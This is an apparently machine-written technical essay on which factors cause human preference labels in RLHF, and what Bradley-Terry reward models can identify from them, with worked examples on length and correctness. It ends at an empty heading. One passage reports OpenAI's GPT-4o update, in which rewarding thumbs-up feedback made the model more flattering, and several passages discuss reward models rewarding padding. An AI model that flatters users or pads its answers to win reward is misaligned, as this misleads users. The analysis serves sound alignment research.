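# Which factors cause human preference labels, and what the data can identify

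## Preference labels, hidden factors and the question of cause

Developers train large language models partly on human judgments of quality. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The developers use many thousands of labels to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

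A preference label records which response a person preferred, but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public collection of feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied only with the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so a current source is worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. It was correct, longer, more cautious and written in full sentences, and any of these features, or several together, could have decided the choice. Knowing which ones did is important if a reward model trained on such labels is to work on responses where these features don't occur together.

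### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two responses side by side and gave their overall preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is the rate expected from a person who picks a given response with probability 0.8 each time, independently. Labels are noisy even within one person, so a model of them has to be probabilistic.

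The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt x has a reward r, which nobody observes, and that the chance of choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that choice.

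To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising this loss over all labelled pairs:

loss = − Σ log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the current scores rank wrongly influence training most. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with an output that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues explain that if this output is a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent the text (4,096 of them for the LLaMA 7B model), training the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' representations. Such a regression puts weight on whatever predicts the labels, whether it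 influenced the annotator or was only correlated with something that did.

### Factors behind the text

A latent factor is an unobserved property of a prompt and response that may affect the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, separate properties of the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task, from properties of the response, such as its style or correctness. They assume that the reward depends on the text only through these factors, which would let a reward model generalise to responses that nobody has compared. Prompt factors matter even though both responses share the prompt, because they can change how much a response factor affects the reward. In their example, people want more concision from a summary than from a piece of creative writing.

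Researchers observe only the text or its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model. The unknown function that turns the latent factors into this text or embedding is called the mixing function, because one number in an embedding may rise with both length and formality. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) treats this function as fixed, with no randomness of its own, and assumes that it is invertible, so that every factor leaves some trace in the data. Recovering the factors then means inverting the function without knowing what it is.

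To discuss causes, we also need a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation that determines each one from its direct causes and independent noise. In a model of preference data, the difficulty of the prompt might affect both the correctness and the length of a response, and these might then determine the annotator's choice, along with some noise. An intervention is an outside change that sets a factor's value or changes its equation, while the other equations stay the same. If a developer forces every response to exactly 200 words, length no longer depends on difficulty, and researchers call the intervention perfect, or hard. If the developer instead asks for responses a third shorter than usual, difficult prompts still get longer answers than easy ones, so the intervention is imperfect. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) relies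 on imperfect interventions, which it calls soft interventions.

An environment is a data source in which some of these mechanisms differ from those in other sources. Two annotator pools or two systems that generate responses can serve as environments. The theory usually requires the mixing function to be the same in all environments. For preference data, this means that length or politeness must show up in the text in the same way whichever system wrote it. That is a substantial assumption to make about two different language models.

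### An example with two factors

In a hypothetical example, annotators respond only to correctness and length. In every pair, exactly one response is correct and exactly one is longer. The annotators pick the correct response 95% of the time when it is longer and 75% of the time when it is shorter. The system generating the responses tends to be wordier when it is correct, so the correct response is longer in 90% of pairs.

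| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Correct response wins | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response is longer | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct response is shorter | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| All pairs | 100% | 93% | 88% |

The Bradley-Terry model fits this pool exactly. When the correct response is longer, it wins 95% of the time, and the log-odds of 2.94 equal the weight of correctness plus the weight of length. When the correct response is shorter, it wins 75% of the time, and the log-odds of 1.10 equal the weight of correctness minus the weight of length. Solving the two equations gives a weight of about 2.02 for correctness and 0.92 for length. Being correct therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 7.5, and being longer multiplies them by about 2.5. Someone who only counted wins would see that correct responses win 93% of the time and longer ones 88%, and might conclude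 that the annotators care about correctness and length nearly equally.

Suppose a different system writes the responses, and the correct response is the longer one in only half of the pairs. The same annotators with the same tastes now choose the correct response 85% of the time and the longer one 60% of the time. This case and the previous one are two environments in the sense above, with responses that are produced differently but judged in the same way.

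### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely, up to a stated ambiguity. Formally, the map from the model's parameters to the distribution of the data is injective up to that ambiguity, so two parameter settings produce the same distribution only if they differ by it. The ambiguity is often harmless. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no choice probability, so only differences in reward are identifiable, not absolute levels. With latent factors, the data cannot determine the order of the factors, or whether length should be measured in words or in the logarithm of words. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim to recover the factors up to a reordering that respects the causal graph and a separate rescaling of each one.

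Too little data is a separate problem. In the two-factor example, the correct response is shorter in only one pair in ten, and we need those pairs to separate the two weights. With 100 comparisons, there are about ten such pairs, and the estimate of the length weight has a standard error of roughly 0.44, nearly half the true value. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error drops to about 0.04.

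Suppose instead that the correct response is longer in every pair. The annotators choose it 95% of the time, which fixes only the sum of the two weights, at 2.94. Weights of 2.02 and 0.92 fit the data perfectly, but so do 2.94 and 0, or 0 and 2.94. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish among these options, however many were collected. This case violates positivity, the condition that every relevant combination of factors occurs. Even where positivity holds, factors observed only through an unknown mixing function can be impossible to identify.

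The two problems can look alike in a trained reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated labels from a formula that weighted the two scores at one quarter and three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the scores were more or less correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy was 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind and 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was reversed. With uncorrelated training data, the corresponding figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. They attribute the lower accuracy to limited data, because every combination of scores could still occur and an infinite sample would have identified the weights.

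### Three targets under one word

Papers on reward models use "causal" for at least three things. A label cause is a factor that would change annotators' choices if it alone were changed. A score cause is a factor that would change the reward model's score if it alone were changed. An intended quality is a factor the designers want to reward, whether or not it affects annotators' choices. An experiment on annotators could establish a label cause, and an experiment on the reward model could establish a score cause, but the designers decide which qualities are intended. A "spurious" factor predicts labels without being a cause in the sense under discussion, so the term is unclear unless the author specifies the sense.

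In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulations to show that the factors that cause labels can differ from the factors that cause a learned reward's scores. They generated comparisons of robot movements from a reward function they had written themselves, so they knew the true causes of the labels. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. After training on about 52,000 comparisons, the learned reward ordered 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, even though it used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. It made this error because nearly all the training movements approached from the front. A robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the head and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

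Label causes and intended qualities are easier to confuse. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) define causal attributes as those "genuinely determining quality", such as factuality, and count length and formatting as spurious. This defines intended quality, but elsewhere they locate the causal attributes in "ground truth/human preferences", as if the two must coincide. They also assume that the relation between causal attributes and reward would stay the same with a different labeller. A taste for long answers that all labellers shared would be just as stable, so this assumption does not separate intended qualities from other causes of the labels. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a causal correction reduces the reward model's weight on length to about zero. That is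 correct for the simulation, which gives length no effect on preference by construction, but the correct weight for the annotators in the two-factor example is 0.92.

Other papers study the reward model's score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can grow longer without becoming wrong. It has a language model pad correct answers to an average of 477 words. The aim is a reward model whose scores don't vary with length when correctness is fixed. This is close to a direct test of whether length affects the score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls length a "well-known spurious feature" and reports that its model's average score hardly changes from short responses to long ones. But these are different responses, not versions of the same one, so the average could also stay flat because two effects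 cancel.

### Length as an unwanted cause

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence that length, or something that comes with it, affects expert annotators' choices. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones by about as many words as they had previously been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, and the share of choices that went to the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change only reversed the sign of the length effect, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance. Yang and colleagues warn that this does not separate a bias towards length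 from a preference for substance, since longer documents may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have altered quality in other ways.

If even part of that effect comes from word count, length is a real cause of the labels, but the designers may still not want the model to reward it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as a target to train towards. Under the first draft, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented in 2024, models should be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A reward model with a weight of 0.92 on length would describe the annotators in the example accurately, but it would also reward padding, which conflicts with that standard.

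The same gap appears with other factors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

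*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 comparisons by clinicians who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The model that the clinicians preferred most often received failing harmlessness ratings 18.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the model second from the bottom of the preference ranking. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank them by safety, but they do show that a preference ranking is a poor substitute for asking about safety.

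However, designers should not reduce the weight on length to zero on every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weaken the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. On some prompts the extra words contain information the user asked for, and designers have to decide which prompts those are.

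## Proofs of what a single pool of comparisons cannot settle

We can prove that data cannot answer a question by finding two accounts that answer it differently but give every possible observation the same probability. In a single pool of comparisons, one group of annotators judges responses from one source, and researchers see only the texts and the choices. Several sets of rival accounts fit such a pool equally well, and a few lines of algebra are enough to construct them.

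### Adding a function of the prompt

Take any reward r and any function c that depends only on the prompt, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so two reward functions with the same differences give every label the same probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes this proof and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. For example, if an answer to a medical question scores 4 and a poem scores 1, that doesn't mean people valued the answer more.

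The same cancellation limits what researchers can learn about prompt factors. Suppose a correct response gains 2 points on most prompts and 3 on medical ones, and every response to a medical prompt, right or wrong, gains another 5. Comparisons can identify the extra point for correctness, because it widens the gap between correct and incorrect responses, but not the 5 points, because they cancel when both responses answer the same prompt. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Liu and colleagues give the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect reward differences.

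Even within one prompt, comparisons may not determine every difference in reward. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across these pairs, then adding the same number to the rewards of both C and D changes no observed probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities if some reward can represent them, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that annotators compare. Predictions for other pairs depend on the assumption that the reward is a function of features that recur across responses and prompts.

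To rank responses to one prompt, developers can set the reward of a reference response to zero. Comparing rewards across prompts requires information beyond the comparison data, such as ratings on a common scale.

### Two factors that always move together

If the correct response in the two-factor example is always longer, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, 2.94. The rival accounts' predictions differ when the correct response is shorter, where the log-odds are the weight of correctness minus the weight of length.

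| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Correct, longer response wins | Correct, shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2.02 | 0.92 | 95% | 75% |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |

There are infinitely many possibilities besides these four. Adding a number t to the first weight and subtracting it from the second leaves their sum unchanged but shifts the log-odds for the correct, shorter response by 2t. Since t can be any real number, the data are compatible with every prediction strictly between 0% and 100%.

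A training run will still return one pair of weights. If both weights start at zero and the two features have the same scale, every update changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends with each at 1.47. The resulting model predicts a 50% probability for a choice these annotators would make 75% of the time. If the embedding represents length at twice the scale, length has four times the influence of correctness and the prediction falls to 15%. Both predictions depend on how the language model encodes the features, even though the annotators' tastes are the same.

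Pukdee and colleagues measure how close a dataset comes to this failure. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, they compute the ratio of the functions' disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the responses where developers will use the model. The dataset's connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if two reward functions agree on every training pair and disagree elsewhere, and the bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to it. For a reward that is linear in its features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the two-factor example, if the factors are uncorrelated in the new pairs, this eigenvalue is proportional to 1 when the correct response is longer in half the training pairs, 0.2 when it is longer in 90% of them, and 0 when it is always longer.

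Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for public datasets. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of responses to instructions. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had connectivities of 0.00033 and 0.000085, and their models were right on 74.0% and 74.8% of the test pairs. A third, SHP, had a connectivity of 0.0015 and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%, despite a lower connectivity than SHP's (0.0009). Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to larger reward gaps. The results fit the idea that safety comparisons vary too little in the features that matter for ordinary instructions, but the four datasets differ in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of connectivity.

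Pairs that break the correlation remove the ambiguity, and so does outside knowledge of one of the weights. In the pool where 10% of the correct responses are shorter, the weights of 2.02 and 0.92 are identifiable, but only because the model assumes that correctness and length add up without interacting. Suppose that length helps a correct response more than an incorrect one, and let d be the extra reward for being both correct and longer. There are now three unknowns and still only two equations:

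correctness + length + d = 2.94

correctness − length = 1.10

With d = 0, the solution is 2.02 and 0.92, as before. With d = 1, it is 1.52 and 0.42. Both solutions fit the data perfectly. To tell these accounts apart, researchers need pairs in which both responses are correct, or both incorrect, and only the length differs.

### Rotating hidden factors

So far, the factors have been correctness and length, which anyone could observe in a response. If researchers have only the text or its embedding, they must recover the factors as well as the weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the statistical theory of recovering independent hidden variables from observed mixtures of them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem has no unique solution when the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible nonlinear function. *Identifiability of latent-variable and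 structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews this result and an older, simpler one about normally distributed factors.

Let z₁ be the accuracy of a response and z₂ its length, and suppose that across the dataset they are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp( −(z₁² + z₂²)/2 )

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

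u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

These are also independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response scores high on u₁ if it is accurate for its length, and high on u₂ if it is both accurate and long, so a researcher might call them concision and thoroughness.

Now suppose that annotators care only about accuracy, with a reward of 2z₁. Since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, the same reward is 1.41u₁ + 1.41u₂. For example, a response with an accuracy of 1 and a length of 0.5 has a concision of 0.35 and a thoroughness of 1.06, and both formulas give it a reward of 2. If the mixing function f turns accuracy and length into text, then rotating u₁ and u₂ back before applying f gives another mixing function, which turns concision and thoroughness into exactly the same text. The account in which annotators care only about accuracy therefore gives the same texts, rewards and choice probabilities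 as the one in which they care equally about concision and thoroughness. Other rotation angles give other accounts, and at 90 degrees the reward depends only on the second factor.

If the mixing function is linear, the ambiguity depends on the factors being normally distributed. Suppose the two factors are uniform instead, so that the responses fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation the square stands on its corner, and a response with an extreme value of u₁ must have a value of u₂ near zero. The new factors are therefore dependent, and a researcher who assumes independence can rule them out. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that independent, non-normal factors that are mixed linearly are identifiable up to their order, sign and scale.

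With nonlinear mixing, independence no longer helps identify the factors. A construction Georges Darmois gave in 1952 shows why. The first factor can be any smooth property of the responses, such as length plus a third of politeness. The second factor is each response's percentile on another property among responses with the same value of the first factor. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever that value is, so the two factors are independent. A further transformation can give each factor any continuous distribution the researcher expects. According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), the construction produces independent factors even when the true factors are dependent, so finding independent factors is not evidence that they are the true ones.

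*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) made the problem prominent in machine learning. It proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many alternative sets have the same distribution, and in each of these every new factor depends on every old one. Much as in the rotation above, we can construct such a set by converting each factor to a normal scale, rotating, and converting back. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven collections of simple images. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without access to the true factors. The experiments used only images, but the theorem is not limited to them.

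If every relevant pair occurs, unlimited preference labels determine the reward of each text up to a shift for each prompt, but not how to divide that reward among factors. Darmois's construction allows the reward itself to be the first factor, with everything else about the response independent of it. We can therefore always explain the labels as caused by one hidden quality, without learning whether that quality is correctness, length or a mixture.

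A reward model can therefore predict accurately on responses like those in its training data while its explanation in terms of factors remains arbitrary. The rival explanations also imply different experiments, because they differ in which edits to a text count as changing a single factor. For the same annotators, raising accuracy by one unit with length fixed adds 2 to the reward, while raising concision by one unit with thoroughness fixed adds 0.71 to accuracy, subtracts 0.71 from length and adds 1.41 to the reward.

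To choose between explanations that fit the data equally well, researchers have to assume more about the factors or the mixing function. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results that use the order of observations in time, or an extra observed variable that changes the factors' distributions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the mixing function, for example by requiring each factor to affect only some of the observed variables. Other theorems use differences between data sources, or environments. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues use differences between annotators. They point out that if all annotators respond to an unwanted factor, this approach cannot distinguish it from a wanted one.

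### Reward, attention and habit

The arguments so far assumed that labels depend only on the difference in reward, and on nothing else about the annotator. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that such assumptions can affect what the labels identify. In one example, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. A person who adds up what has happened so far prefers the first clip, and a person who judges the quality of the driving prefers the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of the second kind identify a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, but that choices of the first kind do not always do so, for example when they contain no noise.

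Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who don't notice everything that matters. In this model, the log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

log-odds = η + β(vᵢ − vⱼ)

where v is the reward the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant, β ≥ 0 is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first response or the more familiar format. All three can differ from pair to pair. The proof that labels cannot separate them is one line long. Choose any rewards and any levels of attention you like, and set each η to the observed log-odds minus β(vᵢ − vⱼ). The model then fits perfectly.

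For instance, if annotators choose a response 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10. The response might be better by 1.10, with β = 1 and no default, or better by 11, with β = 0.1, because most annotators missed a serious flaw in the alternative. It might also be worse by 1, with β = 1 and a default of 2.10 in its favour. Ruling out defaults removes only the last possibility. We can then tell from the labels which response is better, but not whether annotators clearly saw a small gap or mostly missed a large one.

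More labels don't help with this, and when attention is low, even learning the direction of the gap takes many labels. Xing shows that telling whether the gap is +1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1.

Differences in attention can also make a standard reward model rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority favors the better response in every pair. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A.

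Researchers can detect this particular failure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Here the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which sum to 2.0. Xing applied a test based on such cycles to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Giving each model a single score therefore cannot explain the votes exactly, although the best scores come close. The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could be the reason for the cycles, but Xing notes that pooling different prompts and annotators could have the same effect.

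Labels can pass the test even when annotators have defaults. If annotators habitually favor a format, adding b points to any response that uses it, then the reward β·v + b fits the labels exactly and every cycle sums to zero. Showing each pair in both orders would expose a habit of choosing the first position, but not a habit of favoring a format, because the format moves with the response.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley-Terry reward is correct up to its scale. Where these conditions are implausible, researchers need a measurement besides the label. Xing examined an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035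 bits about the size. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on such signals, and compares response times only within groups, such as the judgements of one annotator, because people differ in speed. In simulations, this method matched the standard one using 61% to 83% as much data. It assumes that faster choices within a group indicate stronger preferences, which would not hold if an annotator hurried and overlooked a flaw.

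### Disagreement about a response

Some developers want a reward model to represent disagreement as well as average quality. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons leave both the level and the scale of this model open. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing. Neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, because it cancels in the fraction. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives a probability of 76%, and so does a gap of 3 with standard deviations of 3. Because annotators compare responses only within a prompt, the multiplier can even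 differ from prompt to prompt, so a large s on one prompt need not mean more disagreement than a small s on another.

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors. For each response, they ask how likely its reward is to exceed each threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and the probabilities are 84% and 31%. If the reward is normally distributed, its mean r is 1 standard deviation above 0 and half a standard deviation below 2. The thresholds are therefore 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation s is 2/1.5 = 1.33, and r is also 1.33. Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

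The proof assumes that the anchors measure the same reward as the comparisons. In practice, Fang and colleagues build them from the scores of other reward models or from quality ratings, many of which come from language models. If length raises these scores for reasons that don't affect the annotators, the anchors will put the reward on the wrong scale. Even perfect anchors would not show which factors produced the mean.

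### Pooling annotators with different aims

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study labels that depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each response by its average probability of beating the others.

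The proof uses the fact that the derivative of the loss is zero at the best fit, so for each response, the model's predicted win probabilities must add up to the observed ones. The predicted total rises with the response's score, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate. This is also why B scores higher than A in Xing's example, where B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

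Borda count can differ from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 20% of users are low-income and would gain 10 units from the information, while the other 80% would lose 1 unit to the distraction, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if everyone chooses what is better for them, 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model learns to score responses higher when they omit it. If the low-income students would gain only 2 units, the average benefit becomes −0.4, but every label stays the same. No method that uses only these labels can determine whether mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average.

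The ambiguity disappears if hidden context affects all responses alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when individual deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition because users disagree mainly about one kind of response. Recording each user's income would show who wants the information. To weigh the groups against each other, the company would also need to know how much each gains, for example from ratings on a common scale.

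HH-RLHF contains hidden context by design, since annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined one for 25.1%. A refusal to answer a dangerous request tends to lose under one instruction and win under the other, so the combined model's weight on refusing matches neither group of labels. The developers know which instruction applied to each pair, so they can train separate models. But if annotators interpret a single instruction differently, there is no record of which interpretation each label reflects.

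## Passive comparisons when the factors are already measured

Some preference datasets come with scores for qualities such as truthfulness, or with a record of the instructions the annotators followed. Researchers who trust these measurements don't have to recover hidden factors from the text, so the rotations described in the previous section don't affect them. They still have to work out whether people's observed choices show what they would choose if a developer changed the responses.

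### Choices people would have made

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach this through potential outcomes, the framework statisticians use to analyse drug trials. The "treatment" is a whole comparison, made up of a prompt x and two responses y and y′. Every person has a potential label L(x; y, y′) for every possible comparison, equal to 1 if they would choose y and 0 if they would choose y′. The data contain a person's labels only for the few comparisons they judged. X, Y and Y′ denote the comparison a person received, and L denotes the label they gave. The aim is to learn E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of all people who would choose y if everyone judged this comparison.

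Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start with three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the person's potential label for the comparison they received. It could fail if people favour the response on the left and the dataset doesn't record the sides, because one comparison would then have two potential labels. Unconfoundedness means that people's potential labels are independent of which comparison they received. Positivity means that every comparison had some chance of occurring. Their first proposition is that, under these assumptions,

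E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The first step replaces the average over everyone with the average over the people who received this comparison. Unconfoundedness justifies this because those people have the same tastes on average as everyone else, and positivity ensures such people exist. The second step uses consistency to replace their potential labels with the recorded ones. The last expression contains only observable quantities, and under the Bradley-Terry model its log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two responses.

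### From texts to factors

Positivity is hopeless for whole texts. A dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses, and often only one person judges each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about factors. Latent sufficiency means that the reward depends on the text only through the factors. Latent positivity means that every combination of prompt factors, factors of the first response and factors of the second has some chance of occurring. Their second proposition is that

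E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | factors of x, factors of (x, y), factors of (x, y′)]

Sufficiency implies that people would treat a new comparison the same way as any old comparison with the same factors. Latent positivity implies that the data contain such old comparisons, so their average label gives the expected label for the new one. This result also requires consistency and unconfoundedness, which carry over from texts to factors.

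Latent positivity is weaker than positivity for texts, but it is still a strong condition. If every response in the earlier two-factor example is either long or short, there are four kinds of response and six ways to pair two different kinds. The pool contains only two of these pairings, because exactly one response in each pair is correct and exactly one is longer. The proposition does not cover the other four, such as two correct responses of different lengths. The Bradley-Terry model with separate weights for correctness and length can predict preferences for them, but only by assuming that the two effects are additive.

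When the factors are measured, we can also define the effect of a single factor. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt the average marginal component effect for this. Here it is the probability that a response with some feature beats a response without it when the two match in every other factor. A value of 50% means no effect. The weights of 2.02 and 0.92 in the example give 88% for correctness and 72% for length. The effect is an average over the values of the other factors, and the analyst has to choose how to weight those values, which matters if factors interact. In the rival account from the previous section, where being both correct and longer adds an extra point, the longer of two incorrect responses wins 60% of the time and the longer of two correct ones wins 80%. The effect of length could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often the analyst assumes responses are correct.

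### Factors that researchers omit or measure badly

Latent sufficiency fails if the list of factors leaves out something that affects the reward. The fitted weights on the listed factors then include some of the missing factor's effect. Suppose researchers in the two-factor example measure length but not correctness. Longer responses win 88% of the time, so the fitted weight on length is 1.99, more than twice the true 0.92. If they measure only correctness, the fitted weight on correctness is 2.59 instead of the true 2.02.

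In an ordinary linear regression, omitting a factor that is uncorrelated with the others does not bias their estimated weights. In the Bradley-Terry model it can, because the model uses a logistic function. In the second pool from the example, the correct response is longer in half the pairs, and the longer response wins 60% of the time. If correctness is omitted, the fitted weight on length is 0.41, less than half the true value. The same omission can therefore exaggerate or understate the effect of length, depending on which system wrote the responses.

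One way to reduce omitted-factor bias is to control for the rest of the text, for example with a language model's embedding. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off in this approach between fidelity and overlap. A short summary of the remaining text leaves out relevant factors, which brings back the bias. A full summary may almost determine the feature of interest, so that few texts differ in that feature but match in the rest. For example, a detailed enough description of a response also specifies its length. The paper compares summaries by a robustness value, which measures how much missing information an estimate could withstand.

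Measuring a factor with error is much like leaving part of it out. In the simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, preference equals twice the quality of the content plus noise, and length has no effect. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content, so it puts some weight on length. Suppose content and length both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the measurement error in content also has a standard deviation of 1. A linear regression then gives content a weight of 0.78 and length a weight of 0.73, although the true weights are 2 and 0. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Because length is easy to count and correctness is hard to judge, this error will often make length look more important than it is.

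### Users who write their own prompts

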